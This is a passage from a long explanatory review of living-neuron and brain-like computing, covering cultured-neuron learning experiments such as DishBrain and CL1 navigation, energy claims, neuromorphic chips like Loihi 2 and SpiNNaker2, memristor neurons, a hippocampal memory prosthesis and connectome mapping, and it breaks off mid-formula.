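*Brain organoid reservoir computing for artificial intelligence* (Cai, Ao and colleagues, 2023) describes Brainoware, a system that gives the tissue a larger role. The system had to identify which of eight people was speaking in recordings of Japanese vowels. A trained readout did the classifying, but accuracy rose from about 51% to about 78% as the organoid received more stimulation. The improvement disappeared when the group blocked plasticity with a drug, which is better evidence than a high score alone that the cells changed in a useful way.

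### Training the cells

In closed-loop training, the tissue is supposed to change. Keeping the encoder and decoder fixed ensures that any improvement does not come from them learning the task. The cells' behaviour could still change for reasons unrelated to the task, so these experiments also need controls for the feedback.

In the best-known example, DishBrain, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected flat cultures of human or mouse cortical neurons to the video game Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, 2022). Eight electrodes conveyed the ball's position, and a fixed rule moved the paddle according to which areas of the culture fired more. The cells received brief, regular stimulation after a hit and several seconds of unpredictable stimulation after a miss. This feedback was based on the free energy principle, the theory that neural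 systems act to make their input more predictable.

Over 20-minute sessions, cultures with this feedback kept the ball in play for longer, while cultures without feedback and dishes without neurons did not show the same improvement. Since the decoder did not learn, this is reasonable evidence that feedback changed the cells' activity in a useful way. But the rallies stayed short, and the result does not establish that the free energy principle explains the improvement. Unpredictable stimulation might instead disturb the network until it settles into a pattern that causes fewer misses.

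Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues (2026) used mouse organoids and a harder control problem in *Goal-directed learning in cortical organoids*. The organoids' activity pushed a simulated cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. When performance was poor, a computer sent a training signal, a burst of high-frequency pulses, to selected neurons. In most organoids, signals chosen by a reinforcement-learning program worked better than random signals or none. The comparison with random signals shows that stimulation alone was not enough. But the program had to learn which pulses to send, so the learning system included both the tissue and an artificial trainer.

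Public demonstrations are weaker evidence. In 2026 Cortical Labs publicised neurons on a CL1 playing the shooting game *Doom*. New Atlas' *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* describes another demonstration by the company, in which a culture's firing rate directed a robot dog around a small space. Both demonstrations show that the loop works, but without a comparison in which the cells are absent or their signals are scrambled, it is unclear how much of the skill came from the neurons.

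In an experiment at Dresden University of Technology, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*) trained a decoder to tell handwritten 0s from 1s using one CL1 culture's responses. They then kept the decoder unchanged and gave the culture feedback after each answer. In the best configuration, accuracy was 91.9% before feedback and 95.6% with it, so feedback accounts for at most 3.7 percentage points.

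Even that gain is uncertain, because it comes from the best of 55 sessions with various settings. The other encoding methods all did worse once feedback began, with accuracy in one case falling from 85.9% to 62.1%. With four digits instead of two, accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. The group also shrank the images to 4 by 4 pixels and did not report how well a classifier could do on those images without the culture.

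### Searching for settings that work

The most systematic closed-loop study comes from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) used CL1 cultures to steer an agent around a 6 by 6 grid in search of food. The agent could move forward, turn left or turn right. It sensed only whether the smell of food was strongest ahead, to the left, or to the right or behind.

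The group encoded this signal as a pulse frequency and delivered it to a central patch of electrodes. Three other regions, all equally far from the patch, each represented one move, and the region whose activity rose most relative to its normal level determined the move. Every input electrode carried the same pulses, so the location of the input did not indicate the correct move, and something between the input and the output had to turn a difference in frequency into a difference in location. The encoder and decoder also stayed fixed throughout each trial.

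The difficulty was choosing the pulses. Six properties, including frequency, strength and duration, gave 1,296 combinations. Even if none of them worked, about 13 would be expected to score in the top 1% of random play by luck.

Zhou and colleagues took several precautions against this. They tried each combination on several cultures at once and used the combined score. They then selected 64 combinations from results in two differently prepared groups of cultures, and repeated each one four times in longer tests with other cultures. In this second round, 12 combinations consistently beat the baselines. The process took more than 4,000 hours of play on 26 cultures.

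The second round tested the shortlist but not the final 12, because the group used its results to choose them. Zhou and colleagues say that the settings they identified worked again in different cultures and sessions, but they do not report a separate trial of the 12 that counts every run, successful or not.

The evidence for learning has a similar weakness. Among the top 1% of results, the share of correct moves rose from 39% in the first episode to 53% in the fifth, where chance alone would give 33%. The effect was smaller in the top 10%, which ended at 42%. In the bottom 1%, the share fell from 21% to 16%.

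Zhou and colleagues interpret the fall as adaptation in the wrong direction. But sorting the results afterwards could produce the same pattern without any learning. If each culture's behaviour merely drifted during the test, the runs that drifted towards correct moves would tend to rank highest, and those that drifted away from them lowest.

In one control, dishes containing only the culture liquid performed far below chance, so the electronics could not solve the task alone. In another, the group reassigned the output regions to different moves, and the average improvement vanished. But it used recordings already selected for doing well under the original assignment, so their scores would probably fall even if the original success was luck. No control gave cultures feedback unrelated to their moves, which would have tested whether the feedback's content mattered. The cells may well have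 learned, but a new test of the 12 settings that included this control would be much more persuasive.

### Learning from few examples

Supporters of living computers often claim that neurons need less experience to learn than artificial networks do. In the navigation task, the selected cultures scored 18% to 25% higher than an artificial agent given the same number of moves. The agent needed at least four times as many episodes to reach the cultures' score.

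That agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to predict the long-term reward from each possible move. Zhou and colleagues tuned it extensively, trying about 9,500 settings, but they let it learn from each experience only once, to match the cultures. DQNs normally store and reuse experiences, which is one of the main ways they learn more from limited data.

It was also the only learning algorithm in the comparison. The sensor has three values and the agent has three moves, so a much simpler learner could keep an estimate for each pair in a table of nine numbers. Zhou and colleagues excluded tables and hand-written rules because these would not capture the learning dynamics of neural networks. That makes sense for comparing one kind of network with another, but it leaves open whether the cultures learn faster than the best conventional method.

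Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Neural Cultures*, testing neural cultures against three deep reinforcement-learning algorithms at Pong. The cultures did better when the algorithms got only as much play as fits into a real-time session. These algorithms typically need a lot of experience, so the result supports a claim about deep reinforcement learning more than one about computers in general.

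Learning from fewer moves does not necessarily take less time. In the 12 best navigation settings, stimulation lasted 2 to 4 seconds per move and feedback lasted twice as long, so each cycle took roughly 6 to 12 seconds. A simulated agent can play the same game thousands of times faster. Given many more episodes, the DQN reached about 75% of the maximum score. Learning more from each example would matter most where examples are scarce or expensive to collect, as they can be for a physical robot.

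### Energy

FinalSpark has advertised that living processors use a million times less power than digital ones. This figure is similar to the result of a common comparison between the whole human brain and a supercomputer. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* says the El Capitan supercomputer performs 1.742 exaflops (about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second) using 29.6 megawatts, and estimates that the brain performs about 1 exaflop using 20 watts. By these numbers, the brain is roughly 850,000 times more energy-efficient.

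The comparison depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much computing the brain does. It is also weak evidence about a small culture that performs none of the brain's tasks and needs machinery to stay alive.

Zhou and colleagues measured the power consumption of 67 CL1 units over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts, which covers supporting the cells and communicating with them. If cultured neurons use as much power as the average neuron in a human brain, 200,000 of them would need about 0.05 milliwatts, so the unit would be drawing nearly half a million times as much power as its cells.

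The measurement leaves out the energy needed to grow the cells, which takes months. Staff also provided some of the life support outside the machine, changing the liquid by hand every day for most groups of cultures.

The group contrasts the CL1 with computer workstations that use 579 to 641 watts, but warns that nobody can yet compare their efficiency fairly. A workstation is the wrong comparison for this task because the rival DQN had only eight hidden units and needed a few dozen multiplications to choose a move, which a cheap microcontroller can do with a tiny fraction of a watt. New Atlas argues for counting the energy used by the whole system, not just the neurons. A much larger culture might eventually share its life support among enough cells to be efficient, but no experiment has yet demonstrated an energy saving on a complete task.

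### The dispute over sentience

The title of the DishBrain paper also caused a dispute because it used the word "sentience". Kagan and colleagues meant responding to sensory input through internal processes that adapt, but most readers take the word to mean the ability to feel.

In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues argued that the experiment did not justify calling the cultures intelligent or sentient. Kagan and colleagues replied that they had defined their terms and that the field needed a shared vocabulary.

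The objection is right about the ordinary meaning of the word. Better play at Pong is evidence of adaptation, but a DQN can adapt too, and nobody takes its score as evidence of feeling. The experiment did not test for feeling, so it does not prove that the cells feel nothing either. Zhou and colleagues are more cautious in the later navigation paper, where they speak of learning but avoid "memory", which they say their framework does not yet define.

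### Obstacles to larger systems

Trained behaviour does not last long. In the flash-counting experiment, accuracy began to fall after about two hours because the cultures' responses drifted from those the readout was trained on. Kim and colleagues slowed the decline with a faint light that brightened and dimmed once a second, which kept the network's bursts in step with the input. Accuracy then stayed above 60% for about six hours. After that, the cells gradually stopped responding to rapid flashes.

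Frequent stimulation may also make the tissue less responsive. In *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids*, Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues (2026) gave two organoids ten pulses a day on five days within a week. By the last day, only about 10% of the electrodes detected a reliable response, compared with about 93% for an organoid of the same age receiving its first stimulation. The first pulse of the day still produced a strong response, but later pulses did not. The result is preliminary because there was only one control organoid. If it holds, it is a problem for any organoid computer that has to process inputs continuously.

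Even a culture that kept its training would have a limited life. FinalSpark's organoids can stay active for up to about 100 days in good conditions, and the mouse cultures need replacing after a few weeks. In the navigation study, the neurons matured on the chip for 60 days before testing.

Communication with the cells is another bottleneck. A CL1 with about 800,000 neurons has 60 usable electrodes, or one for about every 13,000 neurons. Each navigation signal had one of three possible values, so it carried at most about 1.6 bits of information, and the cells received one every 6 to 12 seconds.

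More electrodes would help only if different parts of the tissue respond differently. Nadimi and colleagues recorded from 4,096 electrodes and found that a pulse set off an almost simultaneous burst across the organoid. Recording the same burst from thousands of electrodes adds little information.

Like organoids, identically prepared cultures differ from one another. Kim and colleagues sorted more than 500 recordings into four types of activity and found that only two types, which made up 61% of the recordings, were well suited to their task. In the digit experiment, the choice of electrodes mattered a great deal. In later sessions, activity became concentrated in one part of the culture, which reduced accuracy even with the improved settings. A manufacturer would have to test and tune every unit, then keep adjusting it as the cells changed.

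Nobody can copy a trained culture the way a computer copies a file. Cortical Labs freezes young neurons and thaws them later, but only before they form a network on the chip. The closest method to copying is what Kim and colleagues call Knowledge Transplant. They train a readout on one culture, compare how activity in that culture and a second one changes over time, and calculate a transformation that adapts the readout to the second culture. Within about ten minutes, the transplanted readout outperformed the best one trained from scratch. The method saves time, but it transfers the readout's weights, which are in software, and does not change either culture's synapses. If the learning were in the synapses, as closed-loop training intends, the method would not preserve it.

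For now, these problems outweigh the advantages of living cells in most computing. In *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) judge that neuromorphic chips currently outperform living tissue in scalability and robustness. Their opinion is more credible because two of them work for Cortical Labs.

### Consent and regulation

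Human neurons also raise questions about consent that silicon does not, because they carry a donor's genome. Someone who gave skin or blood for medical research may not have expected a company to turn it into neurons and rent them out for computing. A broad consent form might permit this without mentioning it. Withdrawing consent is difficult because laboratories can multiply a line of stem cells indefinitely and share it with others. Companies could avoid much of the problem by recruiting donors for this purpose and telling them the use is commercial.

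The rules that apply are mostly general ones about human tissue, stem cells and personal data, and they differ between countries. In the United States, federal rules on human-subjects research generally do not apply to existing cells that researchers cannot trace to a living donor.

Many laboratories voluntarily follow the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research. In 2021 the society saw no evidence of consciousness or pain in neural organoids that would justify specialised review, but it advised researchers to watch for such concerns as the tissue became more complex. Newer proposals, including the report of the Asilomar meeting, focus on organoids, assembloids and transplants. The cultures that played Pong and searched for food were flat layers of cells, so a rule that applied only to organoids would not cover them.

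## Electronic neurons and brain-like chips

Unlike living cultures, electronic neurons need no feeding, and an engineer can copy a trained digital network from one chip to another as a file. But no circuit reproduces every property of a neuron.

### What the chips copy and what they leave out

An ordinary computer keeps its memory separate from its processor. *Beyond Silicon*, a survey of physical computing (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026), notes that much of the computer's time and energy goes into moving data between the two. A neuromorphic chip splits its memory into many small blocks and puts each one beside the circuit that uses it. On a digital neuromorphic chip, the spikes that pass between circuits are short messages containing little more than an address. The chip does no work for a synapse until a spike reaches it, so a network in which most neurons are silent should need little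 energy.

Real chips follow this plan loosely. SpiNNaker2, designed in Dresden and Manchester, has 152 small processors that simulate neurons in software. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the processors wake at every time step, typically once a millisecond, and update all their neurons, including those that received no input. The chip draws about 0.24 watts even when every processor is asleep.

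The biggest omission is the dendrites, the branches that process a real neuron's incoming signals before they reach the cell body. Most chips use point neurons, which have no branches. Some dendrites respond strongly only when several inputs arrive together, and others can detect the order of inputs. Patel and colleagues describe an attempt to reproduce the input and output of one pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, with an artificial network. The network needed five to eight hidden layers, but one was enough when the modellers removed a type of receptor that amplifies simultaneous inputs.

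The chips also lack glia and most of the brain's chemistry. Some can learn, such as Intel's research chip Loihi 2, which can adjust its synapses based on the timing of spikes and can use another signal that acts a little like a neuromodulator. But many users train a network on a conventional computer and then load the weights onto the chip.

### One spike through Loihi 2

The fruit fly's wiring is a good test of such a chip because it is far less regular than the networks engineers design. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) loaded all of the roughly 140,000 neurons in the adult fly's connectome onto Intel's chips at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Each chip had 120 usable cores, each with 128 kilobytes of memory for its synapses.

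Suppose a neuron sensitive to sugar has just crossed its threshold. Its core resets the voltage and runs a short program that lists the spike's destinations. For each destination, it sends a message with three numbers: a chip, a core, and an index on that core. The receiving core looks up the index in its own memory to find the target neuron, the synapse's strength, or weight, and the delay. For each neuron, the core keeps a separate running total for each upcoming time step, and it adds the weight to the total for the step when the spike is due. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a spike with a delay of 1.8 milliseconds goes into the total for 18 steps ahead. When that step comes, the core adds the total to the neuron's input, updates the voltage with a version of the leaky integrate-and-fire equation, and checks whether the neuron has crossed its threshold.

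One message rarely makes the target fire. In this model a spike at a single synapse adds 0.275 millivolts to an input variable, g, which fades with a time constant τ_g of 5 milliseconds. The voltage follows g more slowly, with a time constant τ_m of 20 milliseconds. Solving the two equations for a single jump in g gives

`V_peak = g × (τ_g / τ_m)^(τ_m / (τ_m − τ_g))`

or about 0.16g. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so a resting neuron needs the equivalent of about 160 single-synapse spikes arriving together.

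The difficult part was fitting the connections into memory. Most fly neurons have modest numbers of connections, but one receives input from more than 10,000 others, and storing each connection separately would have overfilled a core. Wang and colleagues therefore let all inputs that affect a neuron with the same weight share one entry. This cut the largest number of entries for any neuron from 10,356 to 165, and the whole network fitted on 12 chips. The method works only because the weights are fixed. If all the synapses' weights could change through learning, each synapse would need its own entry.

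Even so, each chip held only about 11,500 neurons, out of a nominal capacity of a million. Space for the lists of destinations ran out first, leaving nearly half of the cores' memory unused on average, so better software might fit more neurons on each chip.

The speed depended on how active the network was. Simulating one second of the fly's response to sugar took 4.4 seconds on Brian 2, a standard simulator for conventional computers, and 0.054 seconds on Loihi 2. With coarser time steps, Loihi 2 needed only 0.012 seconds, making it about 350 times faster than Brian 2. Only about 0.3% of the neurons were active in this test. When the group made every neuron fire 40 times a second, the advantage shrank to about threefold at best. The group did not compare Loihi 2 with graphics processors.

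Simulating a fly brain no longer requires 12 specialized chips. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes running a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on one FPGA, a general-purpose chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

### Analogue neurons

Loihi 2 calculates a neuron's voltage as a number, whereas an analogue chip represents it with a physical voltage. In BrainScaleS-2, an analogue chip built at Heidelberg University, each neuron has a capacitor that stores charge as a cell membrane does. Incoming spikes release currents onto the capacitor, some of the charge leaks away, and a comparator circuit produces a spike when the voltage is high enough. The circuit follows the neuron model's equation continuously, so the chip does not need to calculate the voltage in time steps. The spikes still travel as digital messages.

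Because its capacitors are small and its currents relatively large, the chip runs about a thousand times faster than a brain. A learning experiment that would take a day in an animal takes less than two minutes. This speed also makes the chip awkward to connect to a body or a living neuron, because both are much slower.

Two analogue neurons with the same design also leak charge at slightly different rates because of tiny manufacturing differences, so engineers have to calibrate each one or train the network on the specific chip that will run it. The circuits take up space too, so one BrainScaleS-2 chip has only 512 neurons and about 131,000 synapses. It computes in a more biological way than Loihi 2, but on a much smaller scale.

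### The largest machines

The biggest systems join hundreds or thousands of digital chips. Intel (2024) built Hala Point from 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Zhejiang University built Darwin Monkey from 960 of its own Darwin III chips, and insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) gives the machine's synapse count. The SpiNNaker2 machine in Dresden has about 35,000 chips and the highest neuron count. Its capacity in the table comes from the NEST Conference's *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (2025).

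| System | Neurons | Synapses | Power | What it has run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | up to 2,600 W | A conventional deep network, fed random noise to measure efficiency |
| Darwin Monkey | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 2,000 W | By its developers' account, a language model based on DeepSeek and simulations of worm, zebrafish, mouse and macaque brains at various scales |
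| SpiNNaker2, Dresden | up to 5 billion | depends on the model | roughly 8,000–77,000 W for the chips alone, calculated from single-chip figures | Results so far are mostly from single chips; software for the full machine is unfinished |
| Fly brain on 12 Loihi 2 chips | 140,000 | 15 million, after merging contacts between the same two cells | not measured | A published simulation of the fly's response to sugar |

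Sandia also has a smaller SpiNNaker2 system, which Sandia News says can model 175 million neurons.

The neuron counts are the most neurons each system can hold. They don't show how the neurons are wired or what the network computes. Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron and Darwin Monkey about 50, while the human brain has at least 1,000. At the density Wang and colleagues achieved with real fly wiring, Hala Point could hold about 13 million neurons, less than a fifth of the number in a mouse brain.

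Comparisons with animals are misleading for the same reason. Zhejiang University says that Darwin Monkey approaches the neuron count of a macaque, but a macaque has about 6.4 billion neurons. Nobody has a complete wiring map of a mouse or macaque brain, so simulations of those brains must use simplified or statistical wiring. Intel compares Hala Point's capacity to that of an owl's brain, but is more careful, saying that the machine is not intended for modelling neuroscience.

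Newer hardware from 2026 emphasises speed over size. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) describes a Peking University chip that stores data and computes in the same memory array. The team says the chip can model complex brain structures in real time. The speed comparison is with Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor from 2020, and "up to" normally refers to the most favourable task.

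### Energy per synaptic event

The brain's efficiency is the usual argument for copying it in silicon. It uses about 20 watts. If it has 10¹⁴ synapses and each receives about one spike a second, then the energy per synaptic event is

`20 W / (10¹⁴ synapses × 1 event per second) = 2 × 10⁻¹³ J`

or 0.2 picojoules (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). The inputs are rough. With firing rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second and up to 10¹⁵ synapses, the result could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.4 picojoules. It also charges everything the brain does to its synapses, including keeping cells alive and holding their membranes at a resting voltage.

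| System | Energy per event | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | about 0.2 pJ | The brain's whole power use, divided by an estimated number of synaptic events |
| Hala Point | about 7 pJ | Maximum power divided by the peak rate of 380 trillion synaptic operations a second |
| SpiNNaker2 chip | about 700–1,200 pJ | Power of a busy chip divided by its peak rate of 1.8 billion events a second, without external memory or cooling |
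| First-generation SpiNNaker | about 600,000 pJ | Power at the wall socket during a simulation of cortex, divided by the events that occurred |

Only the last row, from Rhodes and colleagues' *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* (2020), is a direct measurement of a machine simulating brain tissue. Such measurements include the energy used by the communications switch, power supplies and fans, as *Constructive community race* (2025) explains. The Hala Point and SpiNNaker2 figures were calculated by dividing one published number by another, and the actual energy use during a simulation would probably be higher. SpiNNaker2's designers expected it to be about ten times as efficient as its predecessor. The table implies a gain of 500 times or more, and much of the difference probably comes from what each figure leaves out.

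Intel also reports an efficiency of 15 trillion operations per second per watt for Hala Point, or 0.07 picojoules per operation. This doesn't show that a silicon synapse uses less energy than a biological one, although the figure seems lower than the brain's, because it counts arithmetic operations in a deep network from which Intel had removed 90% of the connections. The implied total of 20 quadrillion operations per second is about 50 times the number of synaptic operations the machine can perform, so it almost certainly includes operations that the full network would have required but the chip skipped. Counting this way is reasonable for comparing the chip with others running deep networks.

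Even on the most favourable comparable figure, digital chips use tens of times as much energy per event as the brain does, and the chips' events are much simpler.

### Why AI still runs on graphics processors

Neuromorphic chips may save energy, but AI companies still spend heavily on graphics processing units (GPUs), mainly because today's AI consists largely of multiplying big, regular tables of numbers, which GPUs do extremely well. A GPU can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for many inputs, which reduces the energy needed to move data for each calculation.

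Scholze and colleagues showed how much this depends on the task by running individual layers of conventional networks on SpiNNaker2 and on an A100 GPU. For a small layer processing one input at a time, SpiNNaker2 used about a twentieth of the GPU's energy but took nine times as long. For a large matrix multiplication, it used four times as much energy and took about 700 times as long, mostly because it had to keep fetching data from external memory.

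Training is another obstacle. The standard method works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error, but a spike either happens or doesn't, so a small change usually has no effect. Engineers solve this by treating the neuron's response as smooth during training. This works, but the training usually runs on GPUs, so neuromorphic chips are used only after the stage that takes the most computation.

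GPUs also benefit from decades of software and manufacturing experience. Fischer and colleagues argue that digital silicon came to dominate AI for these practical reasons, and that nothing fundamental prevents other ways of computing from doing the same work.

Neuromorphic researchers add that AI is changing in ways that suit their chips. Many large language models now activate only some of their parts for each word, which produces the irregular workload that GPUs handle badly. Scholze and colleagues point to a small language model designed around sparse events, which used 0.065 joules per inference on SpiNNaker2 and 1.19 joules on an A100 GPU. SpiNNaker2 therefore used about one-eighteenth of the energy, but took eight times as long. In another test, training a spiking network on SpiNNaker2 used 31% as much energy per step as on a consumer GPU.

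This is a good case for using neuromorphic chips in robots, sensors and other devices that must respond to one input at a time on little power. For example, SpiNNaker2 can recognise hand gestures from an event-based camera with 92% accuracy, using about 0.7 joules per second of input. The case is weaker in data centres, where GPUs can regain their advantage by processing many requests together. Scholze and colleagues themselves say that neuromorphic demonstrations still lag behind mainstream AI.

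Brain-like chips do not always have an advantage, even in simulating brains. Rhodes and colleagues found that the first SpiNNaker ran a model of 77,000 cortical neurons in real time, which GPUs could not do then, but it used about as much energy as a modern GPU.

### Replacing a circuit with a single device

A digital neuron takes many transistors and a block of memory. Some laboratories are trying to get the same behaviour from the physics of one small device.

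The best-developed device is the memristor, a component whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through it before. Because it retains its resistance, it can serve as a synapse that stores its own weight. Engineers arrange memristors in a grid, with input voltages on the rows and outputs on the columns. By Ohm's law, the current through each device is its conductance G times the voltage V. Currents that meet on the same column add up, so the total in column j is

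`I_j = Σ_i G_ij V_i`

which is the weighted sum that a neuron needs, calculated without moving any weights. IBM has built a chip with 35 million devices of a related type, which change resistance by melting and recrystallising. The weakness is reliability. Patel and colleagues describe the poor consistency of memristors as a bottleneck, since a synapse that drifts or differs from its neighbour has the wrong weight.

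Neurons made from single devices are at an earlier stage. *A spiking artificial neuron based on one diffusive memristor, one transistor and one resistor* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes one from a group at the University of Southern California. In a diffusive memristor, a voltage drives silver ions through an insulating layer until they form a conducting thread, and the device fires. When the voltage drops, the silver drifts apart and the device resets. Because the thread takes time to build up and dissolves by itself, the device has a threshold and a leak without extra circuitry. The neuron's three parts can be stacked in roughly the area of one transistor. Each spike takes energy on the order of picojoules, and the group expects smaller versions to need far less.

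By comparison, the brain's 20 watts come to about 230 picojoules per spike if 86 billion neurons each fire once a second. But a biological spike reaches a thousand or more synapses, while the device only has to produce a pulse. The group tested a larger network of these neurons in simulation. Silver is also hard to combine with standard chip manufacturing.

Most such devices need higher voltages than real neurons use. *Constructing artificial neurons with functional parameters comprehensively matching biological values* (Fu et al., 2025) describes a device from the University of Massachusetts Amherst that works at about 0.1 volts, close to the size of a natural spike. Protein nanowires harvested from the bacterium *Geobacter sulfurreducens* let the silver thread form at this low voltage. Earlier artificial neurons needed about ten times the voltage and a hundred times the power. The group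 connected the device to living heart-muscle cells, and it responded when a drug changed the cells' activity. However, signals went only from the cells to the device, and the cells were not neurons.

Artificial neurons made from conducting polymers have sent signals to living tissue. A group at Linköping University printed some that work below 0.6 volts and used one to make a Venus flytrap close (Harikesh and colleagues, 2022, *Organic electrochemical neurons and synapses with ion mediated spiking*). A later version stimulated the vagus nerve of a mouse. The polymers are soft and respond to ions, as cells do, but the neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second and take up far more space than silicon circuits.

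*Memristive synapses connect brain and silicon spiking neurons* (2020) describes the clearest exchange between living and artificial neurons. Serb and colleagues connected rat neurons in Padua to silicon neurons in Zurich over the internet, through memristors in Southampton. Spikes passed in both directions, and the memristors changed strength according to activity on both sides. The hybrid circuit was tiny, but it worked. None of these devices has taken over the work of neurons that an animal has lost.

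### The hippocampal prosthesis

The closest anyone has come to that in people is a memory prosthesis for the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories of events. The prosthesis consists of ordinary electrodes and a computer. It is meant to bypass a damaged part of the hippocampus by calculating the signals that part would have sent onwards, a goal the engineer Theodore Berger pursued for decades.

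Signals normally pass from a region of the hippocampus called CA3 to another called CA1. Hampson and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, recorded from both regions in eight people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The patients looked at an image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. The group used these recordings to fit a mathematical model for each patient that predicted the spikes in CA1 from those in CA3. While the patient studied new images, a computer ran the model and stimulated CA1 with the predicted pattern.

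Stimulation improved performance on this task by 37% and on a later recognition test by 35%. These effects are large, but the study was small and tested memory for pictures over minutes or hours, not everyday memories. The hippocampus was also still present, and the device strengthened a signal that the patient's own cells were producing, so the study does not show that the device could replace those cells.

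In a later study of 14 patients, Roeder and colleagues (2024) calculated a fixed pattern of stimulation for each category of image, such as animals or tools, a simpler approach than predicting CA1's activity moment by moment. Memory changed significantly in about 22% of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered declines by nearly two to one. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, the share was about 38% and the ratio more than four to one. The people who most need help seemed to benefit most, which is encouraging, but the stimulation sometimes made memory worse, so it is not ready for everyday use.

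Neither version reproduces the tissue between CA3 and CA1. The first is a simulation rather than an emulation because it relies on recordings from a small sample of the neurons involved and leaves out the wiring between them.

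## Mapping a brain's wiring and recording its activity

Unlike the hippocampal prosthesis, an emulation would need a map of nearly every connection in the brain, plus enough recordings of brain activity to show how the neurons respond. Neuroscientists map dead brains and record from living ones, and they have made much more progress on mapping.

### From tissue to wiring diagram

Mapping starts with fixation, in which chemicals lock membranes and proteins in place. For electron microscopy, technicians then stain the tissue with heavy metals and cut or shave it into layers that are often tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The layers must be this thin because the finest branches of a neuron can be less than 100 nanometres across, and losing track of a branch means losing the synapses beyond it.

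The largest finished map covers a male fruit fly. The Janelia Research Campus in Virginia led the work, with Google and several universities. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes running seven microscopes for 13 months. An ion beam in each microscope shaved a few nanometres off the tissue between images, eventually destroying all of it. The microscopes produced 160 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each 8 nanometres wide, from 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue.

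Software then stacked and aligned the images. The microscopes had imaged the tissue in separate blocks, with small gaps where the blocks had once joined. A generative model filled these gaps seamlessly, as Michał Januszewski of Google explains in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. A flood-filling network then traced the neurons. It starts from a point inside a cell and works outwards, adding the neighbouring points it classifies as part of the same cell.

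The tracing program makes split errors, which break one neuron into separate pieces, and merge errors, which join parts of two different neurons. Human proofreaders find and fix these errors. For the male fly, this took about 44 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron. When the project began, its leaders estimated that tracing a fly brain entirely by hand would take 250 people two decades, according to HHMI, the medical institute that runs Janelia.

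Another program located the synapses, finding 46 million transmitting sites and 312 million receiving sites. A further program predicted each neuron's neurotransmitter from the images, which helps to show whether the neuron excites or inhibits its targets. About 82% of the synapses the synapse detector identified were real, and it found about 81% of all real synapses. Two neurons joined by a single synapse therefore have almost a one-in-five chance of appearing unconnected. Connections with more synapses are much less likely to be missed. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing every synapse in a five-synapse connection is 0.19⁵, or about 1 in 4,000.

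A "complete" map contains essentially all the neurons but not all their synapses. The proofreaders checked every fragment with more than 100 synaptic connections, which left many small twigs unattached. In the male fly, only 125 million of the 312 million detected synapses (40.1%) have a proofread neuron at both ends, which is why some accounts give it 125 million connections and others over 300 million. In the female brain map, the proportion is about 42%. If the missing twigs are a fair sample, the map still shows the relative strength of most connections, which is enough to trace the main pathways. But an emulation that needed every synapse would be missing more than half of them.

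### Electrons or light

Electron microscopes produced nearly all the existing maps at synaptic resolution, but they are slow, and their images reveal little about the molecules at each synapse.

Expansion microscopy physically enlarges the tissue before imaging it. Technicians fill the fixed tissue with a polymer gel, attach its proteins to the gel and add water, which makes the gel and tissue swell. A light microscope normally can't separate objects closer than about 300 nanometres. If the tissue becomes 20 times as wide, 300 nanometres in the gel corresponds to 15 nanometres in the original. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best methods have achieved a resolution of about 20 nanometres, enough to trace densely packed neurons in mouse cortex. Coloured labels can also mark particular proteins in the same sample.

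Light microscopes are also cheaper. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation, says in its own roadmap that its approach can match the resolution and speed of electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost. No one has tested this claim on a whole mammalian brain.

The main difficulty with expanding tissue is the size of the result. Stretching it 20 times in every direction increases its volume 8,000 times, so a mouse brain of half a cubic centimetre would become 4 litres of gel. The expansion also dilutes the fluorescent labels by the same factor, and uneven swelling would distort the map. Laboratories have imaged whole expanded mouse brains much faster than electron microscopes could, but only at lower resolution.

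X-ray microscopes, a third option, can image thicker pieces of tissue, which means fewer cuts and fewer seams. They have resolved details smaller than 40 nanometres, but only under specialised laboratory conditions.

### Reducing the cost of correction

Faster microscopes don't help much if people can't correct the results. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, identify manual correction as the current bottleneck in making larger maps. The problem is worse in mammals because their neurons are so long. If errors occur at random, the chance of tracing an axon without any is

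`P = e^(−L/λ)`

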